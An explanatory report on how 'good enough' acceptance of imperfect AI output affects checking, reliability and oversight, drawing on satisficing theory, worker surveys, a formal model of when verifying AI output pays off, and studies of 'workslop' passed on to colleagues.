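# How "good enough" adoption norms shape demand for AI reliability and oversight

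## What is "good enough" AI output, and why might accepting it matter?

A good-enough norm is a shared expectation that AI output with some errors is acceptable for a kind of task. Such norms now cover much routine work, from meeting minutes to automatic subtitles. Some writers on AI worry that these norms reduce what sellers earn by making AI reliable and cause users to lose the habit of checking it, even where a mistake would be serious. Others think people and markets adjust well enough to what is at risk.

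Subtitles are a mostly harmless example. In his blog post *AI Impact*, Oren Eini describes reviewing a video for RavenDB, the database company he runs. The automatic subtitles had "qubits", the units of information in a quantum computer, where the speaker had said "kilobytes". He thought a human transcriber might well have made the same mistake. Checking an hour of text for similar errors would have been so expensive that leaving the subtitles out looked easier. The company fixes the obvious mistakes and spends very little time on it, because Eini's impression is that viewers know a machine wrote the text and are more forgiving, though he did not survey them.

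The accepted standard for transcripts did fall. Eini points out that when people typed out every transcript, the work cost so much that it was reasonable to expect near-perfection. But for a company like his, the usual alternative to an imperfect transcript was no transcript. Viewers who wanted one would have had to run their own software, probably with worse results.

Errors that users accept may still harm someone else. *Name-transcription slop*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, compares YouTube's automatic transcript of a radio programme's closing credits with the names on the programme's website. The transcript got a couple of the names right but others wrong, such as "Candace" for Candice Wang. The mistake hardly affects viewers, but Wang loses a correct credit and had no say in what counts as good enough.

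### Satisficing

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", for stopping at the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. The seller assigns a payoff of 1 to any offer that meets that price and 0 to any lower offer. Although $25,000 is better than $16,000, Simon pointed out that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In that case, a standard, a search and a rule for stopping are enough to make the decision.

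Economists can redescribe this seller as an optimiser who keeps searching until one more search would cost as much as it is likely to bring in. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) accepted the mathematics, which he had worked out himself in the 1950s, but thought that people facing complicated choices seldom know enough to do the calculation. Instead, they set an aspiration, raising it when good options are plentiful and lowering it when they are scarce. The standard for subtitle accuracy fell even as options multiplied, which fits this account because buyers also want low prices and speed, and can do better overall while settling for less accuracy. Nor does the account imply that a good-enough norm is permanent. If near-perfect subtitles became as cheap as today's, people should lose patience with "qubits".

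Simon's 1955 procedure was also stricter than the everyday phrase "good enough" suggests. The chooser decides which outcomes are satisfactory, then keeps searching and gathering information until they find an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. The RavenDB subtitles pass this test, or nearly, since the worst likely result is a puzzled viewer. An unchecked AI answer about a drug dose fails it, however fluently it reads, because one possible outcome is a poisoned patient. Simon's house seller can also read the price off each offer, whereas a user of AI often sees only that an answer looks right and must do extra work to learn whether it is.

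Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics, applied the idea to generative AI in *On Generative AI and Satisficing* in May 2023. He described satisficing as three steps, which are to work out what a good-enough answer requires, look until you find one, and settle for it. He expected ChatGPT to be "marvelous for satisficing behavior and detrimental for everything else". He thought it suited Disney World itineraries, meal plans and memos that nobody will read, but not television scripts, grave diagnoses or tricky legal work. Much of this rested on his low opinion of the models, which he called cliché-generators, and later models have made that opinion outdated. His distinction between the two kinds of task holds up better. As models improve, their output becomes good enough for more tasks, but how good it should be for a given task still depends on how much harm a failure would do.

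Karpf also wrote in 2023 that television studios would accept mediocre scripts if those were cheaper. Two years later, in *Five things I believe about actually-existing AI today*, he argued more generally that owners who want immediate returns decide what is good enough, and that the journalists and doctors who do the work have little say. He gives this as an opinion, without figures. If he is right, the comparison with the house seller fails, because a studio's audience, unlike the seller, has to live with a standard that someone else chose.

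### Reliability, stakes and checking

Reliability, as distinct from ability, is how consistently a system gives output correct enough for the task, including how rare and how visible its errors are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, which act on their own to complete a task, for instance by browsing the web or issuing a refund. They scored the agents on consistency, robustness to changes in wording or tools, predictability and safety. To measure one part of consistency, they ran each task five times and scored it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times in five gets 0.36. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, but so does one that always fails, so consistency is only part of reliability.

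Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, much less than accuracy did. However, the newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, and these models broke rules less often. The tests covered two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service, so they provide little evidence about subtitles or memos.

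Stakes are the size of the loss from an uncorrected error, whoever bears it. An average error rate doesn't show them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes most failures of AI agents as benign and some as catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average.

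Verification is any effort a user makes to find out whether a particular output is right, even just clicking a link. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a study of a company's human-resources tool, found that 52% of respondents never or rarely clicked the sources behind AI answers, and 48% did so sometimes or often. Those figures alone don't show whether the staff checked too little, because that is a question of calibration, the match between how much a user trusts or checks a system and how reliable it is on the task at hand. It was reasonable to click rarely if the answers were nearly always right.

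Oversight is human review that can detect and correct an AI's errors. Someone who is merely present, or who clicks "approve" without reading, does not provide it. Oversight can also fail when two people each rely on the other to check. In *Context Collapse* (2026), a study of generative AI in workplaces, one worker felt sure that customers reviewed the material they received and could ask for revisions, though they now rarely asked for any. The material may have become good enough to need no revision, or customers may have stopped reading closely because they were relying on the worker.

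Overreliance is accepting wrong AI output when the user could have rejected or corrected it. It can be trivial or serious, depending on the stakes. The difficult cases involve silent errors, which only deliberate checking reveals. Whether an error is silent depends partly on the reader. Eini noticed "qubits" because he knew RavenDB had nothing to do with quantum computing, but a newcomer to the company might have believed it.

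### The worry, in four claims

The worry about good-enough norms runs together four claims:

1. People accept flawed AI output in low-stakes work.
2. Their acceptance weakens the reward that sellers get for making AI reliable.
3. It also reduces how much users check.
4. Reduced checking spreads to work where errors are costly.

Acceptance is the easiest of these to observe. RavenDB, for example, publishes its subtitles after fixing only the obvious mistakes. The claim about sellers is economic. If customers will accept a flawed product, a firm may not recover the money it spends on fixing it. Together, the claims describe two ways harm can arise in serious work: products become less reliable, and users become less careful.

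Glyph, a software developer, writes in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?* that skipping verification always creates risks but is very easy to do, because trusting the output saves so much time. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and a few respondents said they had checked results at first but felt less need to as their trust grew. Their answers could equally reflect habituation, in which repetition reduces scrutiny more than the evidence of reliability justifies, or a correct judgment that the tool was usually right about the things they asked.

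Any of the four claims can be true without the others. For example, people can accept flawed output and still check it. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 16 of 22 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their AI tools and none was dissatisfied, yet the complaints included the constant need for human verification. The sample is small, but long-term chatbot users in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) behaved similarly. They assumed output was wrong until they had checked it, and the tool saved them time only when prompting, verifying and repairing together took less time than their old way of working.

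How carefully someone checks AI output can also depend on the task. In a post about programming with AI, Eini describes building three demonstration apps in a week without reviewing the thousands of lines of code, since nobody would have to maintain them. He says this would be unacceptable in most serious work. When his company used AI to port changes in its own software from one programming language to another, he wanted the result reviewed carefully, and found that reviewing had become the slow part of the job.

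Sellers' rewards for quality could shrink even if buyers checked AI output as carefully as before. A studio executive might read every AI-written script and still buy the mediocre ones, paying nothing extra for quality. Careless use of AI in serious work also doesn't have to come from habits formed elsewhere. The US Department of Defense had announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI, and Karpf worries about it handing critical responsibilities to an unreliable model. If that went wrong, the fault would lie in a procurement decision, which doesn't require anyone to have grown lax through low-stakes uses such as meal planning. Lax habits might also spread into serious work without AI having created them, if people had picked them up years earlier from search engines.

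### The opposing view

On the opposing view, good-enough norms are mostly sensible, because an hour spent proofreading subtitles can't be spent on work where a mistake would do harm. People seem to know this. Respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they left output unchecked when they wanted entertainment or the task was unimportant, and checked it when it was going to a client or they would have to answer for it. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they did it at least sometimes. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), participants from small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria likewise avoided relying on AI for particular kinds of facts and judged some tasks too risky for AI drafting. All of these people were describing their own conduct, perhaps flatteringly, but their answers show that they could tell which tasks called for care.

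Buyers with a lot to lose also have reason to pay for quality. A bank that would bear the cost of an error should pay more for a product that makes fewer of them, and a seller without such a product loses the contract. If sellers put the same model into their cheap products, casual users benefit too. These users care about errors as well. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited its users to interviews conducted by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* reports that errors were their leading concern, named by 27%, compared with 22% who named job losses and the loss of human autonomy. These answers don't show that people would pay for fewer errors, but they suggest that the public still cares about them.

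Human review can also make a modest standard safe. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to the fact that a person approves the output before it takes effect. They write that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Accepting "good enough" output from an assistant does little harm as long as reviewers actually read it and buyers demand higher reliability before removing the reviewers.

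People can also become more careful after seeing AI fail. One respondent in the survey by Kelley and colleagues had always checked since receiving references that did not exist, and others had learned to check after seeing mistakes themselves. If so, carelessness corrects itself as long as people notice the failures. About 11% of those who answered said they checked when a result looked suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that these users may not check at all when the only errors are hard to spot.

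## How much imperfect AI output do people accept, and for which tasks?

Workers in the United States keep most of what AI produces for them, usually after light editing. Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July 2026 for *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). Across the tasks they did with AI, respondents used 66% of outputs as produced or with minor revisions. They left only 6% unchanged, so outputs with minor revisions account for about 60%. They revised another 27% more extensively, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

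The polling firm Ipsos ran the survey on a panel that it recruits by sampling home addresses, which makes the respondents more representative than volunteers would be. Ipsos (2026) puts the margin of error at 3 percentage points for the whole sample and higher for subgroups such as workers who use AI. Epoch AI asked about ten common knowledge-work tasks, including analysing data, reading documents and maintaining records. Respondents described their editing task by task, so someone who produces fifty AI-assisted reports a week counts no more towards the 66% than someone who produces one.

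Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality, and it found no consistent relationship between editing and time saved. A worker may leave a draft alone because it is good or because they barely read it. A minor revision can also leave errors in place, as when someone rewrites the greeting of an email but misses a wrong date.

Workers also rarely handed AI a whole task. The share who gave it all or nearly all of the work was highest for designing software and computer systems, at 10%, and was below 7% for the other nine tasks. Much of the accepted output was therefore part of something a person kept working on, and that person may have found errors later.

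### Using output without evaluating it

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), 66% of surveyed employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating the information. The match with Epoch AI's 66% is a coincidence, since the two figures measure different things.

The survey reached over 48,000 people, including more than 32,000 workers, in 47 countries from late 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The university's team conducted the research independently, but KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells AI services, paid for part of it.

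The 66% includes everyone who gave any answer other than "never": 24% had rarely relied on unevaluated output, and 42% had done so sometimes or more often. Summaries omit some of this detail. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* accurately reports that two-thirds of employees "have used" output without evaluating it. The full report's executive summary describes them as "relying on" it, which sounds like a habit.

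Gillespie and colleagues also asked about good habits, such as checking that output is accurate before using it and considering a tool's limitations. For each of five such habits, between 42% and 56% of employees said they practised it most of the time or always, and no more than 7% said never. Many of the people who had skipped a check must therefore check often at other times.

Employees with AI training were more likely than untrained colleagues to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), but they were also more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% against 40%). They may examine some kinds of output closely and accept others with little checking, but the survey didn't follow individual tasks, so its results can't confirm this.

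In the same survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. This figure too includes everyone who didn't answer "never", and it doesn't measure how serious the mistakes were. It also leaves out errors that nobody discovered.

More recent surveys of how often people check AI output are smaller, and most come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. In December 2025, Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed 1,012 employed US adults and found that 40% reviewed AI output every time, 25% most of the time, and 35% rarely or only occasionally. The 35% appears to combine the 18% who said they usually trusted the output as it was with the 17% who said they reviewed it only when something seemed off. As Kelley and colleagues warned, people who wait for something to seem off may miss errors that are hard to spot.

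A bigger problem with these numbers is that 59% of the survey's respondents said they had not used AI tools for work. Resume Now doesn't say whether those people answered the question about reviewing. If they did, more than half of the respondents were describing what they imagined they would do.

In June 2026, WalkMe, an SAP-owned company that sells software for getting staff to use AI and other tools, surveyed 2,037 US workers who used AI on the job. According to its report, *The AI Confidence Trap* (2026), 90% felt confident using AI but only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. In a report for Fortune, *Workers are lying less about AI*, Lichtenberg (2026) took this as a sign that workers had stopped policing themselves, but noted that WalkMe sells the fix for the gap it found. But WalkMe asked about confidence, and people can be confident with AI because they know how to catch its mistakes.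 The low first-try figure suggests that most respondents look at the output, since they could hardly have noticed otherwise that it didn't work.

### Which tasks people are fussy about

People say they want more accuracy from AI at work than in their personal lives. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a survey of 300 adults in the US, UK, Canada and Australia, conducted through the online panel Prolific in September 2024. Of the 170 who rated the importance of accuracy in both settings, 67.0% called it very or extremely important in AI tools they used for work, and 32.9% said the same of tools they used in their personal lives. The share choosing "extremely important" was 24.1% for work and 8.8% for personal life.

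The paper's abstract gives the wrong z-score for the "extremely important" comparison. A z-score measures the size of a difference relative to the variation expected from chance alone. The abstract gives 6.29, which belongs to the broader comparison between 67.0% and 32.9%, while the body of the paper gives 3.80. Either value would make chance a very unlikely explanation, so the error doesn't affect the finding. The raw counts are just as persuasive, since 29 people called accuracy extremely important only for work and 3 only for personal life.

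A second discrepancy is harder to dismiss. The appendix lists 14.0% of respondents as missing an answer about work and 14.3% as missing one about personal life, so at most 28.3% could be missing one or both. Yet the paper excludes 43.3% for that reason. These figures can't all be right, which leaves some doubt about who the 170 were.

Respondents who relied more on AI to do their jobs were less likely to rate accuracy as more important at work than at home. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that heavy reliance may indicate comfort with occasional errors. If so, this would be an early hint that using AI lowers people's standards. But the same pattern would appear if heavy users had become stricter about AI in their personal lives, and the analysis doesn't separate the two explanations. Heavy users were also not significantly more likely to rate accuracy as less important at work than at home.

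The survey also didn't define "accuracy", so some respondents may have been thinking of an answer with no errors and others of one that was roughly right. It measured what people said was important, but not whether they checked anything or would pay for better output. If Simon's account of satisficing is right, standards may have risen since September 2024 because better models made accurate answers easier to get.

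Even so, the difference between work and home affects how common good-enough norms are, because a lot of AI use is personal. In Epoch AI's March 2026 poll, *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, about half of employed users used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The other half used it mainly for personal tasks, where people say accuracy matters less.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI* gives results from another Resume Now survey, which asked workers where they trusted AI most. Research or information gathering came first with 24%, followed by writing messages and updates (14%), summarising (13%) and data analysis (9%). Only 3% named planning or strategy. Respondents picked only their top area, so the others may also trust AI for planning, but the ranking still puts routine work ahead of judgment. Research coming first is worrying, because a false fact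 in a fluent answer is a typical silent error.

Trust falls much further for high-impact decisions. In a separate WalkMe study of 3,750 workers and executives in 14 countries, only 9% of workers trusted AI for such decisions.

Most engineers, whose errors can injure people, say they check AI output. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI But Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes a survey of over 400 engineering professionals and students by Omni Calculator, which runs a calculator website. Nearly nine in ten said they verified AI output before relying on it. They valued AI mostly for speed; 71% said it saved time, and only 9% said it improved accuracy. Allwork.Space connects their caution to the legal, financial and safety consequences of errors. That is plausible, but the survey didn't include people in safer work for comparison, and engineers may also check more because their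 training helps them spot wrong numbers.

The Melbourne and KPMG survey provides some evidence that people do not take more care with AI when errors could do more harm. After accounting for how often people used AI, Gillespie and colleagues found no differences between industries in complacent or inappropriate use. If workers did adjust their care, one might expect less of such use in health care than in the arts. The comparison is crude, though. The measure counts other misconduct, such as uploading company data to public tools, alongside unevaluated output, and a hospital employee may be using AI to write a newsletter. Health care workers could also be showing caution by not using AI. Employees in health care, government and transport reported the lowest use of AI at work, at 43% to 47%, compared with 72% to 85% in information technology, media and finance.

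### Why the figures differ

The results below seem to describe workforces with very different habits, but they are mostly answers to different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | US workers, on tasks they do with AI | Output used unchanged or with minor edits | 66% |
| Epoch AI | The same | Output used with no change | 6% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries who use AI | Ever relied on output without evaluating it | 66% |
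| Gillespie and colleagues | The same | Regularly engage critically with AI | About half |
| Resume Now | US workers, possibly including non-users | Review output every time | 40% |
| Kelley and colleagues | US adults who gave a usable answer | Check output at least sometimes | 75% |
| Allwork.Space | Engineers and engineering students | Verify output before relying on it | Nearly 90% |

A hypothetical accountant who uses AI every day adjusts the tone of most drafts and checks nearly every figure, but once, on a busy afternoon, she forwarded a summary unread. Most of her output belongs in Epoch AI's 66%. She belongs in the Melbourne 66% because of the unread summary, and also among the employees who regularly engage critically. Resume Now would not count her among those who review every time, while Kelley and colleagues would count her as someone who checks. Her answers could support a news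 story about either careless or careful workers.

Much of the confusion comes from treating three kinds of acceptance as one: accepting an output after reading and improving it, accepting it unchecked, and accepting it when it is wrong. Only accepting wrong output can be overreliance, and none of these surveys measured it, because the people running them didn't know which outputs were wrong.

People who check less AI output can still pass on fewer errors if their tools are more accurate. Suppose one worker checks nothing but uses a tool that is right 99 times in 100. She passes on one error in every 100 outputs. A second worker checks everything, but his tool is wrong 30 times in 100 and he catches half the errors, so he passes on 15. He would appear more careful in a survey of checking, and in a sense he is, but his colleagues would be better off with her output. Estimating how much wrong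 output people accept takes both an error rate and a detection rate, which researchers can get from experiments where they already know the right answers.

All of these surveys also rely on self-reports. Gillespie and colleagues kept theirs anonymous to encourage honesty, but still thought it might understate complacent use because people prefer to look conscientious. Respondents may also count a quick read as a review. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults in July and August 2026, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate. Some workers who say they review every output are probably checking whether it sounds right, which would catch awkward phrasing but miss an invented statistic.

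Surveys of what happens to AI output may also miss abandoned attempts. In WalkMe's *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (2026), 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand at least once in the previous 30 days. WalkMe calls this outright rejection, which is a strong term if it happened only once in the month. But a worker who gives up on AI and writes a memo herself may no longer think of it as a task she does with AI. Surveys would then overstate how often people settle for the AI's output.

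### How well the evidence supports the first claim

The worry about good-enough norms starts with the claim that people accept flawed AI output in low-stakes work, and that acceptance is well established. Epoch AI's sample is reliable enough to show that US workers keep most AI output with little editing, and the Melbourne survey shows that using some output without evaluating it is common in many countries. How often people use AI still limits how much work this affects. In Gallup's February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees, 13% used AI daily and 28% used it at least a few times a week.

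There is less evidence that the accepted output is flawed, or that people know it is. The most suggestive figure comes from *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), by SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals. In that report, 41% of workers said they used AI in their work, and 44% of those identified their output as "AI slop", slang for low-quality machine-made content. If they pass that output on anyway, they are knowingly accepting poor work, and colleagues may have to correct it. But some of them may have been describing first drafts that they went on to fix.

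The "low-stakes" part of the claim rests mainly on what people say they care about. They report stricter standards for work than for personal life and little trust in AI for weighty decisions, which is what the opposing view would predict. None of these surveys recorded what was at stake in the outputs people left unchecked. The 42% of employees who at least sometimes rely on output they haven't evaluated may be doing so for lunch invitations or for contracts, and the claim is secure only if the tasks are low-stakes, like the invitations.

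## When is it rational not to check AI output?

Skipping a check is rational when the time and effort of checking outweigh the losses the check is likely to prevent. A check prevents a loss only if the output is wrong and the user can both spot the error and fix it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically. The worker in the model has no bad habits and knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so habituation can't explain any skipped checks.

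### The value of a check

The worker has one task and can do it by hand or delegate it to an AI. After delegating, the worker decides how much effort to spend verifying the output, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand. The net gain from verification effort s is:

(1 − p_a) × [(b + l) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

- p_a is the probability that the AI's output is right, so 1 − p_a is its error rate.
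- b is the worker's benefit if the task succeeds, and l is the worker's loss if it fails.
- p_w is the probability that the worker gets the task right by hand.
- C_w is what doing the task by hand costs the worker in time and effort.
- φ(s), or "phi of s", is the probability that effort s reveals an error when there is one.
- C_v(s) is what that effort costs the worker.

The bracketed term is the value of catching an error. Turning a failure into a success is worth b + l, because the worker gains the benefit b and avoids the loss l. Redoing the task, however, costs C_w and succeeds only with probability p_w. The worker gets the bracketed value only when the AI has made an error and the check finds it, but incurs the cost of checking every time.

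Huang and colleagues assume that checking has diminishing returns. A quick read finds the obvious mistakes, and finding the rest takes slower work such as recalculating figures or asking an expert.

### A worked example

The paper illustrates the model with b = 8, l = 6 and p_w = 0.75, in arbitrary units. Suppose doing the task by hand costs 2.5, checking costs s, and φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2s), which describes a worker who is good at spotting errors. The remaining results in this example and its variations below are this report's calculations from the paper's formulas.

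Catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. If the AI is right 65% of the time, the net gain from checking with effort s is 0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s, or 2.8 × φ(s) − s. The net gain is highest when (1 + 2s)² = 5.6, which gives an effort of about 0.68. At that level, the worker catches about 58% of the AI's errors. About 20% of tasks still fail, either because the worker missed the error or because they caught it and then got the task wrong themselves.

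If the AI is right 95% of the time, the net gain is only 0.4 × φ(s) − s. The first bit of effort adds 0.8 for every 1 it subtracts, and further effort adds even less, so the best effort is zero. The worker then catches no errors, but only 5% of tasks fail.

| AI accuracy | Best checking effort | AI errors caught | Tasks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.68 | 58% | 20% |
| 80% | 0.39 | 44% | 13% |
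| 90% | 0.13 | 21% | 8% |
| 95% | 0 | 0% | 5% |

Failures fall at every step, even though the worker checks less and less. With these settings, the worker should stop checking altogether once accuracy passes about 94%.

Higher stakes make checking worthwhile again. With the 95%-accurate AI, the worker should start checking once their own loss from a failure exceeds about 8.7, up from 6. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the loss would have to exceed 62. So not checking a very reliable tool can be sensible even for fairly important work, though not where a failure would be disastrous. Experiments would be needed to show whether real people start checking at these points.

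Making checks easier also helps. If checking were half as burdensome, the worker with the 95% accurate AI should put in an effort of 0.13, which would catch about 21% of the errors. This is one reason to treat a click on a source link differently from an hour of proofreading.

In the model, all failures of a task are equally bad. When some errors would do far more harm than others, the sensible amount of checking also depends on how harmful the worst plausible errors would be.

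The worker also has to know the AI's accuracy. If they believed that the 65% accurate AI was right 95% of the time, they would check nothing, and 35% of tasks would fail instead of 20%. Someone who never checks may not discover their mistake, especially if the AI's errors are hard to notice. An occasional check is worth more than the formula implies, because the worker also learns from it how far to trust the AI on later tasks.

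### Why behaviour can change abruptly

The model predicts that workers will either do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result (verified delegation), or delegate it and check nothing (pure delegation). Partial delegation can at most tie for the best choice, because each extra bit of delegation brings the worker the same gain or loss as the last. If delegating some of the work leaves the worker better off, delegating all of it is better still.

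As a result, two nearly identical workers can behave very differently. Suppose the AI is 65% accurate and both workers have only a tenth of the earlier worker's ability to spot errors. Checking isn't worthwhile for either of them. Delegation saves them the effort of doing the task by hand, but it lowers the chance of success from 75% to 65%, an expected loss of 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. If the effort is slightly below 1.4 for one worker and slightly above it for the other, the first does everything by hand and fails 25% of the time, while the second delegates everything, checks nothing and fails 35% of the time.

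A more accurate AI can make such workers fail more often. If its accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, the success they lose by delegating is worth only 0.7. Someone for whom doing the task by hand is a burden of 1 now switches to pure delegation, and their failure rate rises from 25% to 30%.

Getting better at checking can also lead to more failures. In their illustration, Huang and colleagues rate the ability to spot errors from 0 to 1, and the good checker in the worked example scores 1. Suppose a task takes 1.25 units of effort to do by hand. A worker who scores 0.25 does it by hand and fails 25% of the time. At 0.26, checking is just useful enough to make delegation worthwhile, so the worker delegates, checks the output, and fails about 29% of the time. The worker is still slightly better off because the saved effort outweighs the extra failures.

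These reversals occur only when the AI is less accurate than the person using it. If the AI is at least as accurate as the worker, delegating without checking doesn't lower the success rate. Huang and colleagues chose the accuracies of 65% and 75% to make the effects visible, not to describe any particular tool. As AI improves, it will be less accurate than the worker on fewer tasks. But it can still be less accurate when the work depends on something it doesn't know, such as what a client said on the phone.

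How sudden the shifts are also depends partly on the assumption that each additional bit of delegation is worth the same. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rose more steeply as workers delegated more, some workers delegated only part of the task, and the change became gradual. Some still delegated even when it was bad for their employer.

Time pressure has a similar effect. In another variation, workers had limited time or attention, which could make both manual work and careful checking impossible. Some who would otherwise have done the task by hand delegated it to AI and didn't check the output. Their choice was rational, but the fault arguably lay with whoever set the workload.

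### Why a rational choice can harm the employer

Employers often have more to lose from a failed task than the worker doing it. In the paper's illustration, the employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, while the worker gains 8 or loses 6. The employer also bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort, for example through higher pay for harder work.

For the poor checker with the 65% accurate AI, doing the task by hand takes effort worth 2.5. Delegating without checking saves the worker that effort and loses them 1.4 in success. This leaves them with a net gain of 1.1, so the choice is not a mistake for them. The employer, however, loses 26 × 0.10 = 2.6 in success and saves only 0.75 on effort, for a net loss of 1.85.

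The conflict is milder with the 95% accurate AI. The good checker from the worked example does no checking, but the employer would prefer an effort of 0.75, which would catch 60% of the AI's errors and cut failures from 5% to 2.75%. That would be worth about 0.34 per task to the employer and cost the worker about 0.51. Even without checking, the employer is much better off than when the worker did the task by hand and failed 25% of the time.

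Huang and colleagues also applied the model to records of a clinician reading chest X-rays. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 of 38 cases working alone, the AI in 14, and the clinician with the AI's help in 15. The model implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better working alone.

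This is weak evidence, since a difference of two cases could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues also excluded cases where the clinician appeared to have overridden a correct AI output, because their model assumes that people never do this. Real reviewers sometimes do, which makes checking less valuable than the formula suggests. The researchers present the exercise as a demonstration of how to apply the model, not as confirmation of the theory.

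### Who pays when nobody checks

The worker's loss, l, includes only the harm a failure does to the worker. If an error mainly harms someone else, the worker may have little reason to look for it, however serious it is. A minor example is the YouTube transcript that got Candice Wang's name wrong. At work, the harm often falls on the colleague who receives the document.

Researchers at BetterUp, a leadership coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab named this problem "workslop" in the Harvard Business Review in September 2025. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reported that they defined it as AI-generated work that "appears polished but lacks real substance". In an online survey in August and September 2025, the researchers asked full-time US desk workers to estimate how much of the work colleagues had sent them in the past month fitted a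 description of workslop.

According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, 40% of respondents believed they had received workslop in the past month. On average, workers estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. They said each instance took them 1 hour and 51 minutes to deal with, about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the work themselves. If these estimates are right, the sender saved at most about an hour and a half, less than the recipient lost.

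Some of the study's numbers are hard to reconcile. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,004 people in one place and 1,150 in another. Fortune (2025) described the survey as ongoing when the results came out, so the larger figure may include later responses. BetterUp also puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and at over $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000. But $186 a month for all 10,000 employees would be about $22 million a year, so the $9 million figure makes sense only if the $186 applies just to the roughly 40% who had received workslop.

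In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, Collins (2025) argued that the workslop survey couldn't show that AI was destroying productivity, as the Harvard Business Review headline claimed. The survey didn't establish what respondents would have received without AI. People produced plenty of bad work before AI, so someone who sends AI slop might otherwise have sent slop of their own. The survey also asked about bad AI work but not about good AI work or the time that AI saved. Collins doubted the quality of some answers too, because 10% of respondents said that receiving workslop made colleagues seem more creative, capable and trustworthy.

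His objections are convincing about total productivity but matter less to the question of who does the extra work. AI could save a company time overall and still leave some employees fixing their colleagues' work. But the survey doesn't show that the senders skipped a check. Some may have read the work carefully and thought it was fine.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later survey at JetBrains, a company that makes software development tools. Of the 299 employees who answered the question, 55% said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. They lost an average of 1.6 hours a week to it. Employees in technical roles who assessed the company's two AI coding agents reported that the tools saved them a median of 10 hours a week.

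At face value, these figures suggest that AI saved JetBrains far more time than it wasted, but the figures for time saved and time wasted come from different groups of respondents, and people can misjudge how much time AI saves them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them faster. JetBrains also sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually keen on them.

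Team leads were also more likely than other employees to have handled suspected AI material (73% compared with 50%), but they didn't report greater benefits from AI. Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Report* (2026) found a similar pattern in an April 2026 survey of 2,078 US workers. It found that 63% of executives and vice-presidents had fixed or redone a colleague's work that relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of employees without management duties. Senior people review more of other people's work, so they probably corrected more of it before AI as well.

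News reports sometimes use "workslop" more loosely. Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026) applies it to the time people spend revising any AI output, including their own. In that survey, by the automation company Zapier, 92% of workers said AI made them more productive, despite an average of 4.5 hours of revision a week. People who correct their own AI drafts have good reason to stop using the tool if revision takes too long, but people who pass the drafts on uncorrected have less reason to stop because they don't spend that time themselves.

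### When the recipient does the checking

Leaving the check to the colleague who receives the work can be efficient if that colleague is much better than the sender at spotting errors. A junior employee could spend an afternoon on an AI-drafted contract and miss a problem that a lawyer would see in a minute. In Founder Reports' survey, 77% of workers said they reviewed a colleague's work more carefully when they knew AI had been involved, so some checking does move to the recipient.

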